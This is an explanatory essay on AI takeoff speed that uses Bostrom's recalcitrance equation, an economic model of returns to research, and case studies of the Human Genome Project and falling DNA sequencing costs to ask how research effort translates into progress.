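# Historical cases of rapid progress under heavy investment, and what they imply for AI takeoff

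## Takeoff, recalcitrance and how past programmes can be measured

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence would go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Nobody has observed one, and researchers disagree about how long it would last. Some of their evidence comes from other technologies. Governments and companies spent heavily on sequencing the human genome, building the atomic bomb, making vaccines and shrinking transistors, and the technology advanced quickly. Other expensive programmes fell short of their aims. Learning about AI from these cases requires separating how much effort people applied from how hard the problem was, because histories of the programmes tend to mix the two.

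### How fast is fast

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He classified takeoffs by how long it takes to get from a system of roughly human level to "strong superintelligence", an intellect vastly greater than all of present-day humanity's combined. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The speed matters because a slow takeoff would give governments time to react and let people test each somewhat stronger system before the next arrived. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, an online survey of how the terms are used, compares Bostrom's scheme with rival ones.

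Other writers define fast and slow differently. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff fast if it takes days, weeks or months and slow if it takes years or decades, so a three-year takeoff is slow by their definition and moderate by Bostrom's. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines takeoff speed by world output, without reference to human-level machines. He calls takeoff slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be abrupt by ordinary standards, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year.

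Speed is also distinct from discontinuity, which is a jump in some measure of technology worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. If a machine's performance has improved by 10% a year and then doubles overnight, the jump is worth about seven years. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume for planning purposes that AI ability will rise fairly smoothly with computation and research effort. They also think it plausible that automated research will make that effort increase steeply, in which case the same smooth progress could look like a jump when plotted against time. Forecasting takeoff therefore requires knowing how progress responds to effort as well as how it has changed over time.

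### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom put the relation into one line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of well-directed effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement requires. Katja Grace, in *Superintelligence 6*, her notes for a reading group on the book, treats the equation relating the two as true by definition. The dispute is over how the two quantities will change.

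Bostrom assessed the recalcitrance of the known ways of making minds or groups of minds more capable. Better public health and diet have steeply diminishing returns. Organisations are very hard to improve. People put a vast amount of work into improving them, yet the world becomes only a couple of percent more productive each year. He thought recalcitrance for AI was hard to judge but might be very low. One last insight might make many existing pieces work together, a system that could read well might absorb the whole internet quickly, and a project could buy more hardware.

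Bostrom's claim about optimisation power is firmer. He expected effort to surge as AI neared human level, because its new abilities would attract interest and money. Shah and colleagues note that he made a similar point in 1998, when he argued that AI's usefulness climbs steeply near human level and draws in further funding. Later the system reaches what he called the crossover, after which its own work drives most of its further improvement. Effort then grows with the system's ability, so each gain helps to produce the next. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not exclude a slow one. Grace is among the readers who found his argument too weak to support that conclusion.

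In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse quantify a more recent version of the surge. They put the growth of global research effort at under 5% a year and estimate that the cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. While the AI share is small, this growth has little effect on the total. Once the AI share rivals the human share, the total begins to grow at something like the AI rate.

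A surge in effort may not speed up progress much if recalcitrance rises too. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, worked through the algebra. Suppose that part of the effort comes from a team of outside engineers and the rest grows in proportion to the system's own intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, because the system makes the easy improvements first, the two increases come to cancel each other and intelligence approaches linear growth. Benthall did not think this decisive, since nobody knows whether recalcitrance will rise or fall. But because the outcome depends on recalcitrance, it is the quantity to look for in the historical record.

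### Why a steep curve may hide a hard problem

A chart of progress does not show recalcitrance. Suppose a battery programme and a laser programme each make their product ten times better in five years. The battery programme has the same budget every year. The laser programme starts with that budget, but its backers raise it steadily to a hundred times the original amount by the end of the five years.

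If both improve at an even pace, their charts are identical, with a gain of about 58% a year. The battery team spends the same amount on each of those gains. The laser team spends a hundred times as much on the same percentage gain at the end as it did at the start, and more than twenty times as much as the battery team over the whole period. Recalcitrance, measured as effort per percentage gain, stays level for batteries and rises a hundredfold for lasers. Someone who saw only the performance figures could not tell the two problems apart. They could not learn much from a flat chart either, because the problem may have been hard or hardly anyone may have worked on it.

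The laser case is plausible. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) breaks growth into the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, and measures both across a range of industries, products and firms. Research effort rose substantially while productivity fell sharply. The best-known example is the regular doubling of transistors on a computer chip, which now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The doubling continued because the growth in effort offset the fall in productivity.

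### The research model

Benthall points out that Bostrom supplied no units for intelligence, optimisation power or recalcitrance, so nobody can estimate his equation as it stands. Economists have a close relative that they can estimate. It goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it as

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

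The symbols mean the following.

- A is the level of the technology, on whatever scale one uses for its performance, and dA/dt is the speed at which that level rises.
- R is research input, a measurable stand-in for optimisation power such as yearly spending, the number of researchers or the number of experiments.
- δ (delta) is a positive constant that converts units of research into units of progress.
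- λ (lambda) lies above 0 and no higher than 1, and sets how much additional parallel effort adds to the speed of progress.
- β (beta) is greater than 0 and sets how quickly further improvements become harder as the technology advances.

Doubling the speed takes twice as many researchers when λ is 1 and four times as many when λ is 0.5. This loss is called "stepping on toes" because people who work in parallel duplicate or obstruct one another's work. The equation has no term for serial bottlenecks, which are steps that take a fixed time however much anyone spends. Bostrom's example was the genetic enhancement of human intelligence, which has to wait for children to grow up.

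β stands for fishing out, the tendency of later improvements to need more effort because people have already found the easier ones. At β = 0 there would be no such tendency, and a given effort would always buy the same percentage gain. At β = 1 the same effort buys the same absolute gain each time, so that the percentage halves whenever the technology doubles. Above 1 even the absolute gains shrink. Tadepalli gives two examples from AI. Researchers learned to remove duplicated text from the web pages on which they train models, and they corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. Both were easy gains, and nobody can make either of them twice.

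The kinship with Bostrom's equation appears if one divides both sides by A, which turns the speed of progress into a growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ R^λ ÷ A^β

Effort, less what is lost to stepping on toes, is on top. The difficulty that builds up as the technology advances is underneath. For A to grow at a constant rate this fraction has to stay constant, so R^λ and A^β must rise in step. R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and A^β at β times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives

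β × (growth rate of A) = λ × (growth rate of R)

and therefore

growth rate of A = r × (growth rate of R), where r = λ/β.

So under steady growth, performance grows r times as fast as research input. If r = 2 and research input grows by 3% a year, performance grows by about 6% a year. Under steady growth, cumulative research input grows at the same rate as yearly input, so r is also the number of times performance doubles each time cumulative input doubles. In this model, once AI does the research, AI progress can sustain its own acceleration only if r exceeds 1.

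The laser programme's budget rose a hundredfold, or 6.6 doublings, while performance rose tenfold, or 3.3 doublings, so r is 3.3/6.6 = 0.5. Suppose the backers then freeze the budget at its new level, and that λ is 1. Over the next five years the lasers improve about 2.4-fold, compared with tenfold over the previous five, even though the programme spends more in total.

Estimating r is harder for the battery programme. Its budget did not grow, so if its progress were truly steady, β would have to be zero and r would have no finite value. Real programmes are more likely to be in a temporary period of fast progress, and then the estimate depends on how much effort came before. If the team had already worked for five years on the same budget, cumulative input doubled during the tenfold improvement, and r (again with λ at 1) is about 3.3. If it had worked for 45 years, cumulative input rose by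 only a ninth, and r is about 22. Estimating r for any historical case therefore requires a record of effort from before the fast years, and often no one kept one.

Actual estimates are less extreme. The best data come from computer chess, for which Shah and colleagues report that Ege Erdil and colleagues found an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At that value, each doubling of cumulative research made chess software about 1.8 times as efficient.

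One weakness of the model is that it reduces all effort to a single number. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's early GPT models, which he finds implausible. The objection also applies to historical cases, since a crash programme that doubles its staff seldom doubles the number of exceptional people working on it.

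### What to count

Effort can be approximated by money, people or trials. Spending figures are usually the easiest to find, but budgets mix research with buildings and production lines, and when a field becomes fashionable, some of the new money goes into higher salaries for the same people. Head counts avoid the salary problem but have Tadepalli's problem. Trials, such as experiments run or designs tested, are the most direct measure of the search, where someone recorded them.

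In AI research, the estimate of r can depend heavily on which input is measured. Tadepalli uses staff growth at leading laboratories, about 2.4-fold a year, and compares it with growth in algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation a system needs to reach a given level of performance. His central estimate is that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year, which gives an r of 1.07. Shah and colleagues warn that a model with labour as its only input gives overly optimistic results because it leaves out experiments, some of which need a lot of computation. They cite growth of about fourfold a year since 2010 in the computation used for the largest training runs. Using that figure instead of staff growth lowers r to about 0.66. This is no better as an estimate, because training runs are a rough proxy for experiments and the two series cover different years, but changing the input alone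 was enough to move r from above the threshold of 1 to below it.

Progress is also hard to estimate precisely. Tadepalli gives a range for efficiency growth of about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. If staff growth is held at his figure, that range implies an r between 0.5 and 2.3.

For older technologies the usual measures of progress are cost, speed and yield, which can give different results for the same programme. A wartime project that pays double to finish in half the time has done well on speed and badly on cost. Cost can also fall for reasons that have little to do with research, such as cheaper materials or larger factories. The choice of scale also affects the result. Halving the width of a transistor lets four times as many fit on the same chip, so each doubling in fineness is two doublings in density. For the same researchers and chips, measuring progress by density therefore gives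 an r exactly twice as high as measuring it by width.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the work of Bloom and colleagues, raises a related doubt about the finding that ideas are getting harder to find. It accepts the result for their specification, which compares the number of researchers with the percentage rate of growth, but questions why that should be the benchmark. The doubt has some merit, because going from a million units of performance to two million adds a thousand times as many units as going from one thousand to two thousand. If the later step took 18 times as many researchers, each of them added about 55 times as much in absolute terms. Measured per unit of absolute gain, the batteries in the imaginary programmes became ten times easier to improve over the five years, while the lasers became ten times harder instead of a hundred. Percentages are still the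 better choice for the question of takeoff, because the dispute is about whether growth rates will rise. But "harder" in this literature means harder per percentage point, so ideas can get harder to find even while each researcher accomplishes more than their predecessors did.

Grace compared funding for renewable energy in OECD countries, which rose steeply around 1980 in response to the oil crisis, with several indicators of technical progress. She saw surprisingly little relationship, and some of the progress curves were almost straight. She describes this as a quick look at one example. Public funding may have been a small part of the total effort, the new money may have gone into duplicated work, or its results may have arrived years later, spread over a long period. These explanations imply different returns to research, and the charts alone are not enough to tell which of them apply.

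This analysis needs failures as well as successes, because if every programme in the collection had succeeded, we couldn't learn how often heavy spending produces very little progress. The programmes that fell short provide that evidence, since their effort is on record and rapid progress did not follow. The number of cases examined also matters when estimating how likely sudden jumps are. Katja Grace and colleagues searched widely through the history of technology and found several advances worth more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure. Because it took such a wide search to find them, Grace concluded that the base rate for such a jump in AI is fairly low, according to Shah and colleagues.

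## The Human Genome Project, 1990 to 2003

The Human Genome Project was an international effort to work out the order of the roughly 3 billion chemical units, or bases, in human DNA. Governments and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for it. It began in October 1990, and by April 2003 twenty centres in six countries had produced what its leaders regarded as a finished sequence. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, uses the project as evidence that technology advances exponentially, because halfway through the schedule almost none of the sequence existed and the project still finished early. But the basic method of reading DNA predated the project, and much of the late surge came from using that method on an industrial scale, which the schedule left until the end.

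### How to read three billion bases

The project used Sanger sequencing, which the British biochemist Frederick Sanger introduced in the 1970s. A laboratory makes many copies of a stretch of DNA in a mixture that contains a few altered bases. Copying stops wherever an altered base goes in. This happens at random, so the mixture ends up with copies of every length. An electric current then pulls the copies through a gel, where short ones travel faster than long ones. A dye shows which of the four bases each copy ends with, so reading the colours from the shortest copy to the longest gives the sequence.

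One such reading, a "read", covers only a few hundred bases. Laboratories sequence anything longer by shotgun sequencing. They break many copies of the DNA at random into overlapping pieces, read the pieces, and have a computer join them where they overlap. Because the breaks are random and reads contain errors, each base has to appear in several reads. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* (Wetterstrand and LoTempio) describes reads of 500 to 600 bases and cost accounts that assumed every base was read six times. At 500 bases a read, that makes 36 million reads for one human genome. In the mid-1980s even the best-equipped laboratories could produce only about 1,000 bases a day, according to *The Human Genome Project* (2003) by Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, who led the American and British parts of the project. At that rate, one laboratory would have needed about 49,000 years to produce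 the reads for one genome.

Shotgun assembly has trouble with repeated stretches of DNA, because a read from one copy of a repeat looks like a read from another. The project's teams therefore mapped each chromosome first. They located landmarks along it, cut the DNA into large overlapping pieces and used the landmarks to order them. They could then shotgun-sequence each piece separately and know where the result belonged.

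### What the money bought

| | Plan or goal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US spending | $3 billion | about $2.7 billion |
| Duration | 15 years | about 13 years |
| Sequencing capacity | 500 million bases a year | about 1,400 million bases a year |
| Cost per finished base | $0.25 | under $0.09 |

The project did better than its plan on all four counts, but the plan was not the first estimate. Wetterstrand and LoTempio trace the earliest estimate, about $100 million over ten to twenty years, to discussions at the University of California in 1984 and 1985. Later workshops raised it. In 1988 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended spending $200 million a year for 15 years, which became the $3 billion budget. The project cost 27 times the first estimate.

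The $2.7 billion also paid for much more than reading the human genome. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which ran the project for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), lists technology development, maps, the genomes of other organisms, bioethics research and management among the items. It estimates the human sequence separately:

- The maps cost at least many tens of millions of dollars and probably hundreds of millions.
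- A draft, covering about 90% of the genome, took 15 months, from April 1999 to June 2000, and cost about $300 million worldwide.
- Turning the draft into a finished sequence took until 2003 and cost about $150 million.
- Earlier sequencing of small regions, which the final version reused, probably cost tens of millions.

The first sequence cost between $500 million and $1 billion in total. NHGRI estimated that a second sequence of the same kind would have cost about $50 million in 2003, because the maps, methods and trained centres already existed.

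Which of these sums counts as effort depends on what is being measured. The $450 million for drafting and finishing is mostly production spending, like a factory's running costs. The research input in the model of returns to research is closer to the money for technology development, plus what the centres learned by practising on yeast, worms and flies. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, reject the $2.7 billion as a baseline for later costs because it covers so many activities and leaves out other countries' contributions.

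The fall in unit cost is uncertain for the same reason. The original budget was about $1 per base and the final cost was under $0.09, an apparent improvement of more than elevenfold. But only the $1 figure covers the whole project, so the cost of production itself fell by a smaller factor.

### How new the technology was

Although the sequencing method was known, Schloss writes in *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond* that existing methods were plainly inadequate when planning began. Sanger's chemistry worked, but it was slow and expensive and needed too many skilled workers. In his account, the project's technology grants produced evolutionary improvements in the short term: better reagents, smaller volumes, robots and more reliable procedures. NHGRI also funded radically different ways of reading DNA, but these mostly matured after the project ended.

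Genetic mapping, which orders landmarks by how often relatives inherit them together, was an exception. By 1991 people doubted that the project would produce a detailed enough map. Then, as Guyer, Wetterstrand and Peterson recount in *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project*, the field switched to a new kind of landmark that laboratories could test more quickly and share more easily. The project had aimed for 600 to 1,500 landmarks, and it reached 3,000 in September 1994. NHGRI was then able to cut its funding for genetic mapping. Recalcitrance fell because someone found a better technique, and a larger budget for the old one would probably have achieved less.

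### The surge of 1999 and 2000

In February 1999 the centres had sequenced less than 15% of the genome. At a meeting in Houston, Francis Collins, the director of NHGRI, proposed finishing the draft by the spring of 2000, 18 months earlier than planned. Production would have to rise about tenfold within months. Collins and colleagues recall that earlier attempts to raise it more than two- or threefold in a year had nearly always failed. By January 2000 the centres were together reading 1,000 bases a second, day and night. They announced the draft that June.

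New machines were an important reason for the acceleration. Older sequencers ran the DNA through a flat slab of gel, which technicians had to prepare and load. The new ones used hair-thin capillaries and loaded themselves. Russo's *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing* reports that Robert Waterston, who directed one of the largest centres, named new and improved sequencers first when he explained the acceleration to a scientific meeting in 2000. The machines came fresh off the production line in 1999 and worked poorly for the first few months.

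The best evidence that the machines mattered comes from the project's rival. Celera Genomics, founded in May 1998 to sequence the human genome, did so in nine months with 300 capillary machines, according to *The Celera paper* (Weitzman 2001). It made 175,000 reads a day, which at 500 bases a read is about 1,000 bases a second, the same speed as the twenty public centres together. The company and the loose international federation of public centres organised the work very differently, so the most likely reason they reached this speed at about the same time is the equipment they had in common. Averaged over the nine months, each of Celera's machines produced about 180,000 bases a day, 180 times the output of a whole leading laboratory in the mid-1980s.

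Faster machines would have achieved little if the steps before and after them had stayed slow. The centres had spent years automating sample preparation, writing software to interpret the signals and assemble the reads, and building systems to track the work. Collins and colleagues write that the fundamentals of all the required advances were in place by the Houston meeting. Such improvements are hard to date, so they leave no visible jump in the record, and someone reading a chart of output would attribute the whole gain to the machines that arrived last.

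Money contributed less to the surge than its speed suggests. NHGRI's budget for its sequencing centres rose from about $71 million in 1998 to $150 million in 2000, according to yearly figures in Wetterstrand and LoTempio. At an unchanged cost per base, that would have doubled production. If output grew about tenfold, everything else combined raised it roughly fivefold. This estimate is crude because NHGRI was only one of the funders and the relevant months do not match its budget years.

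Some of that factor of five came from a lower standard. Before 1998 the project aimed for a finished sequence, with at most one error in 10,000 bases. A draft could have ten times as many errors and far more gaps, and it did not need the laborious final stage in which people resolved difficult stretches. When the draft was announced, only about 20% of the genome was finished, and the rest took nearly three more years.

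The effect of concentrating funding in a few large centres is harder to assess. The three centres that came to dominate NHGRI's programme received 51% of its sequencing budget in 1996 and 87% in 2000. NIH had used its yearly reviews to favour productive centres and phase out weak ones. Collins told The Scientist that the pilot phase had shown economies of scale (*Genome Project Moves Up Deadline for 'Working Draft'*). Large centres probably did work more cheaply, but the money moved to them in the same years as the new machines arrived, and nobody ran a comparison that would separate the effect of scale from that of the machines.

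Popular accounts give Celera most of the credit. The company planned to shotgun-sequence the entire genome at once, without mapping it first, and to sell access to the result. Its announcement surprised the public project. NHGRI had its centres compare the two strategies over the summer of 1998, and in October the project adopted a new plan, with a draft by 2001 and a finished sequence by 2003. In 1999 the project moved the draft deadline up again, partly because of the threat of a private monopoly on the data.

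Yet NHGRI had been planning since the middle of the decade to expand production in 1999, and it published its call for proposals in January 1998, before Celera existed. Celera deserves much of the credit for the decision to make a draft first and for the draft's date, but less for the capacity that made the draft possible. This account comes largely from officials of the public project, who had reason to play down their competitor, but the date of the call supports it.

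Celera also relied partly on public work. It combined its own reads with the public project's data, and public grants had helped to develop capillary sequencing. *Notes from a Revolution*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes critics who had argued that ordinary research would sequence the genome without an organised project. Celera's success therefore gives their argument only limited support.

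### Kurzweil's one per cent

In the version Fortune quotes, Kurzweil says that only 1% of the genome was done after seven years of a 15-year project, and that critics thought the goal impossible. He argues that the project was on schedule, because 1% doubled every year for seven years is more than 100%. The argument has persuaded people who doubt some of his other claims. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a commentary on his forecasts about reverse-engineering the brain, calls the genome an excellent example of exponential progress.

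Kurzweil's starting figure is roughly right, though the date is uncertain. The project was seven years old in October 1997. Guyer and colleagues report that the public database held 22.8 million finished bases at the end of the pilot projects' second year, in about 1998. They describe this as about 5% of the genome, but it is less than 1% of 3 billion bases. That count may cover only part of the world's output, because NHGRI put the completed share at about 6% in the autumn of 1998. The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed* (2005) gave Kurzweil's example as 2% complete after ten years, which is wrong because the draft was already out by the ten-year mark.

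The growth rate is also roughly right. The finished share rose from 6% in late 1998 to essentially 100% in April 2003, which is four doublings in four and a half years, or one about every 13 months. At that pace it would have been about 17% in June 2000, and it was actually about 20%. The draft grew much faster, from under 15% to about 90% in 16 months.

However, the curve measures accumulated output, which can grow exponentially without any improvement in technology if managers keep expanding sequencing capacity. NHGRI's sequencing budget grew more than eightfold between 1996 and 2002, from $23.3 million to $199.3 million. The technology also improved, but the percentage of the genome completed reflects both better technology and greater capacity. Kurzweil attributes its growth to the technology alone.

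His argument also treats the 1% as a sign of how far the technology had come, but the figure was largely the result of a decision to postpone most of the sequencing. The National Research Council had advised in 1988 that sequencing methods should improve before large-scale work began, and the first phase went mainly to maps and smaller genomes. In 1994 Waterston and John Sulston, who were sequencing a worm, proposed to start large-scale sequencing of human DNA, at least two or three years before NIH had expected to pay for it. Outside experts backed them, but NIH chose a compromise and funded pilot projects from 1996, intending to expand in 1999 if the pilots succeeded. A project that leaves most of its production to the last third of its schedule will show a steep curve even if the technology does not improve.

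Some of the delay was unintended. The pieces of DNA that the mappers grew in yeast often lost sections or joined parts of different chromosomes. During the pilots, mapping fell behind sequencing, and the centres ran short of mapped DNA to sequence. The centres also claimed stretches of the genome and discouraged others from working on them, so NIH staff had to write rules for giving up regions that a centre was too slow to sequence. This is an example of the "stepping on toes" effect, even though the work should have been easy to divide.

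It is still debatable whether waiting was wise. If better machines were coming anyway, starting early would have meant paying far more to sequence the same bases. But Schloss points out that the production centres helped manufacturers find and correct faults in new equipment, so an earlier start might have brought better machines sooner. For Kurzweil's purposes, the case shows that a straight-line projection from early output can badly underestimate a project that is still building its tools, but not that technologies double on schedule without the budgets and decisions that this one had.

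### What "finished" left out

The 2003 sequence contained 2.85 billion bases and 341 gaps. It covered about 99% of the euchromatin, the more loosely packed part of the genome that holds most genes, but lacked most of the densely packed remainder. About 5% of the genome was missing if the whole is 3 billion bases long, or about 11% if it is 3.2 billion, an estimate in use in 2001.

Most of the missing DNA was highly repetitive, including the centromeres, the narrow points where the two halves of a duplicated chromosome join. The project's laboratories could not reliably grow such DNA in bacteria or yeast, and reads of 500 bases were too short to match to a particular copy of a repeat. More machines of the same kind would not have solved either problem. Nanopore sequencers, which draw a strand of DNA through a tiny hole and can read 150,000 bases in a row, have since read regions that no other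 method could. NHGRI first funded the idea in 1995, and the first commercial machine went on sale in 2015.

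## The fall in DNA sequencing costs since 2001

The cost of sequencing fell much further after the Human Genome Project than during it. Producing the data for one human genome cost NHGRI's centres about $95 million in September 2001 and about $525 in May 2022. Commentators often cite sequencing as a technology that improved faster than computer chips, and it did, but nearly all of its lead came in the four years after October 2007, when the centres replaced the Sanger method with a different one. Costs fell much more slowly before and after those years, and no surge in public spending preceded them.

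### The phases of the decline

The table below divides NHGRI's figures from Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand's *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* into five periods. The last column shows NHGRI's Moore's law comparison, which starts from the same $95 million and halves every two years.

| Period | Cost per genome, start to end | Halving time | Moore's law figure at end |
|---|---|---|---|
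| Sept 2001 to Oct 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.15 million | 20 months | $11.9 million |
| Oct 2007 to Oct 2011 | $7.15 million to $7,743 | 5 months | $2.98 million |
| Oct 2011 to April 2015 | $7,743 to $4,211 | 48 months | $885,000 |
| April to Oct 2015 | $4,211 to $1,245 | 3 months | $744,000 |
| Oct 2015 to May 2022 | $1,245 to $525 | 63 months | $78,000 |

In October 2007, the cost of sequencing projected from Moore's law was less than twice the actual cost. Four years later it was nearly 400 times the actual cost, and in October 2015 about 600 times. Actual costs then fell more slowly than the projection for more than six years, and by May 2022 the ratio was down to about 150.

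Extrapolating the recent trend would have predicted these costs badly. A forecast made in October 2007 from the previous six years of data would have put the cost of sequencing a genome at about $1.3 million in October 2011, nearly 170 times the actual cost. A forecast made in October 2011 from the previous four years would have put it at about $8 in October 2015, when the actual cost was about 150 times as high.

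Costs also fell unevenly during the Sanger years. They halved about every 14 months until April 2004, then about every 28 months until October 2007, which is slower than Moore's law. *DNA sequencing at 40* (Shendure, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2017) describes the same slowdown in laboratories, where by 2004 a machine could read 600 to 700 bases for a dollar and further improvements had become "increasingly marginal". The easiest improvements seem to have been used up, although a change in accounting may exaggerate the slowdown. Around 2004 NHGRI stopped counting some development costs, and the recorded cost halved between October 2003 and April 2004.

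Sequencing costs were also falling before the table begins. NSF's *A chart showing the change in DNA sequencing costs* puts the cost of a base at about $10 in 1986 and 10 to 20 cents in 2001. The cost therefore halved every 27 to 32 months, so the fast years interrupted a long period of fairly ordinary progress.

### What the cost figures measure

NHGRI calculated most of these figures without sequencing a human genome. The centres reported their cost per million bases for whatever they were sequencing, which in the early years included chickens, honeybees and sea urchins. NHGRI multiplied that cost by the amount of data a human genome would need.

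The amount of raw sequence needed for a genome depended on the method. NHGRI assumed six readings of each base for Sanger sequencing, but from April 2008 it assumed 30 because the newer machines produced much shorter reads, which are harder to place. The cost of a genome therefore fell less than the cost of raw sequence between October 2007 and October 2011, about 920-fold compared with about 4,600-fold. The halving time was five months for the cost of a genome and four months for the cost of raw sequence.

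NHGRI's cost figures include labour, chemicals, overheads and sequencing machines, whose price is spread over three years. They leave out the development of new technology, quality control and most data analysis. The figures are therefore a fair measure of production costs, but they include almost none of the spending on the research behind sequencing.

The curve bends sharply in January 2008, when the centres' reported costs switched to the new machines. The first of these had been on sale since 2005, and according to *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, the institute often collected data on new machines before they went into production but left those data out of the curve. Some of the progress that appears in 2008 had therefore happened earlier. The cost fell 21-fold in the year after October 2007, which would have taken about seven years at the previous rate. That would count as a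 discontinuity in these centres' production costs, but it is weaker evidence of a sudden advance in the underlying technology.

Larger figures for the total decline start from a higher cost. Switzerland Omics' *When sequencing became infrastructure* (2026) puts the fall since the Human Genome Project at more than a million-fold, while NHGRI's series falls about 180,000-fold. The million-fold figure requires starting from the $500 million to $1 billion spent on the first human sequence. That amount is not directly comparable with later costs, because it paid for assembling a sequence from scratch, while later spending pays for short reads that a computer aligns to the existing sequence.

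### Reading millions of fragments at once

The new method is called sequencing by synthesis because the machine reads DNA while an enzyme builds a copy of it. The version that came to dominate originated at Solexa, which the chemists Shankar Balasubramanian and David Klenerman founded in 1998.

1. Technicians break the DNA into short fragments and attach a known sequence to the ends of each.
2. They spread the fragments over a surface, where an enzyme copies each one on the spot until it forms a tight cluster of identical copies.
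3. They wash the surface with another enzyme and a supply of the four bases. Each kind of base carries a dye of its own colour and a chemical block. The enzyme adds one base to each growing strand, and the block prevents it from adding a second.
4. A camera photographs the surface. The colour of each cluster shows which base it has just gained.
5. A chemical step removes the dyes and blocks, and the cycle begins again.

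After 100 cycles, the machine has read 100 bases from every cluster. Each cycle washes and photographs all the clusters at once, so a surface with ten million clusters needs the same number of steps as one with ten thousand.

In Sanger sequencing, by contrast, the altered bases stop the copying permanently, and every read needs its own reaction and its own run through a gel or capillary. Engineers shrank the reactions and automated the handling, but the work still grew in proportion to the number of reads.

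At 2004 prices, this was far from the goal of a $1,000 genome. Covering the genome six times with 650-base reads takes about 28 million reads, or $28 million at a dollar each. For a total of $1,000, each read would have to cost less than four thousandths of a cent, including equipment and labor. It is hard to see how a method that needs a separate reaction for each read could reach that price.

One company, Microchip Biotechnologies, tried to push the old Sanger method as far as it would go. NHGRI's *Advanced Sequencing Technology Awards 2004* includes its plan to put the whole process on a chip. The company expected to cut costs a hundredfold and read about 7 million bases a day per machine, which it considered close to the best this kind of Sanger sequencing could do. At that speed, one machine would need seven years to cover a human genome six times. By 2017, Shendure and colleagues report,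 a single sequencing-by-synthesis machine could read a trillion bases in two days, about 70,000 times as fast.

Shendure and colleagues date an early example of the replacement method, reading DNA by adding one base at a time, to 1988, about twenty years before the fall in NHGRI's costs. *Cultivating DNA Sequencing Technology After the Human Genome Project* (Schloss, Gibbs and colleagues, 2020) describes the rivals that existed in 2003 as older ideas that nobody had fully developed. The method needed enzymes that would accept the altered bases, blocks that came off cleanly and a way to copy fragments in place. It also needed the Human Genome Project's reference sequence, because Solexa's machine produced reads of 35 bases when it first sequenced people, and reads that short are of little use without a reference to match them to.

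### Public money before and during the fall

NHGRI began a programme in 2004 to replace or radically improve the Sanger method. It aimed to cut the cost of sequencing a genome a hundredfold within five years, to about $100,000, and another hundredfold in the five years after that, to about $1,000. NHGRI (2004) announced more than $38 million for the first round, over two or three years. Eleven teams worked towards the $100,000 genome and seven towards the $1,000 genome.

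Later rounds were smaller. Grants came to $32 million in 2005 (Powledge, *Genomes galore*), just over $13 million in 2006 (UPI, 2006) and $18.7 million in 2012 (Fierce Healthcare, *NIH grants focus on tech creation to improve gene sequencing*). The last round, in August 2014, came to about $14.5 million over two to four years, including $4.5 million in the first year (NHGRI, *NIH awards $14.5 million to research groups studying newest DNA sequencing techniques*). Worth, in an interview with Jeffery Schloss, who ran the grants, puts the total at about $220 million, which would average about $22 million a year over the programme's life.

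UPI reports that NHGRI put about $380 million into sequencing technology between 1990 and 2006, or roughly $24 million a year. This total overlaps with the earlier one, and the two may not count the same things, but they give no sign that public spending on the technology rose much before the steep fall in costs. NHGRI's budget for its sequencing centres, which paid for production, fell from a peak of $199 million in 2002 to about $124 million in 2007 and $110 million in 2011. Yet between October 2007 and October 2011, the centres produced about 870 times as much sequence as in all the years before.

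NHGRI changed who received the money, which spending totals don't show. In *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond*, Schloss counts 67 investigators who won awards under the programme between 2004 and 2013, 35 of whom had never had NIH funding. NHGRI had looked for physicists, chemists and engineers.

The effect of the grants is harder to judge. Schloss writes that they helped pay for versions of virtually all the newer commercial sequencing technologies. The clearest case is 454 Life Sciences, a Connecticut company that received awards of $2 million and $5 million in 2004. Its method places DNA fragments on beads in hundreds of thousands of tiny wells, where a firefly enzyme gives off light whenever a strand gains a base. Pincock, in *The DNA behind DNA*, describes the company celebrating the launch of its machine in autumn 2005.

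But a machine that went on sale a year after the award must already have been well advanced. In its project summary, the company described an instrument it had developed and proposed to improve the reads and the software. The money probably sped up 454's progress more than it caused it. 454 also didn't drive most of the fall in the curve, since its costs appear in only one of NHGRI's reports, for the three months to January 2008.

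Solexa was not among the recipients in 2004, although several teams on the list were working on similar chemistry. Three recipients, 454, Agencourt and Stephen Quake's group at Stanford, led to commercial machines, but all three lines had ended by 2017. A funder who had put all its money into the most promising candidates of 2004 could easily have missed Solexa, the eventual winner. Judging the programme by the fate of those machines would be too harsh, though, because they also gave Solexa's backers a reason to hurry.

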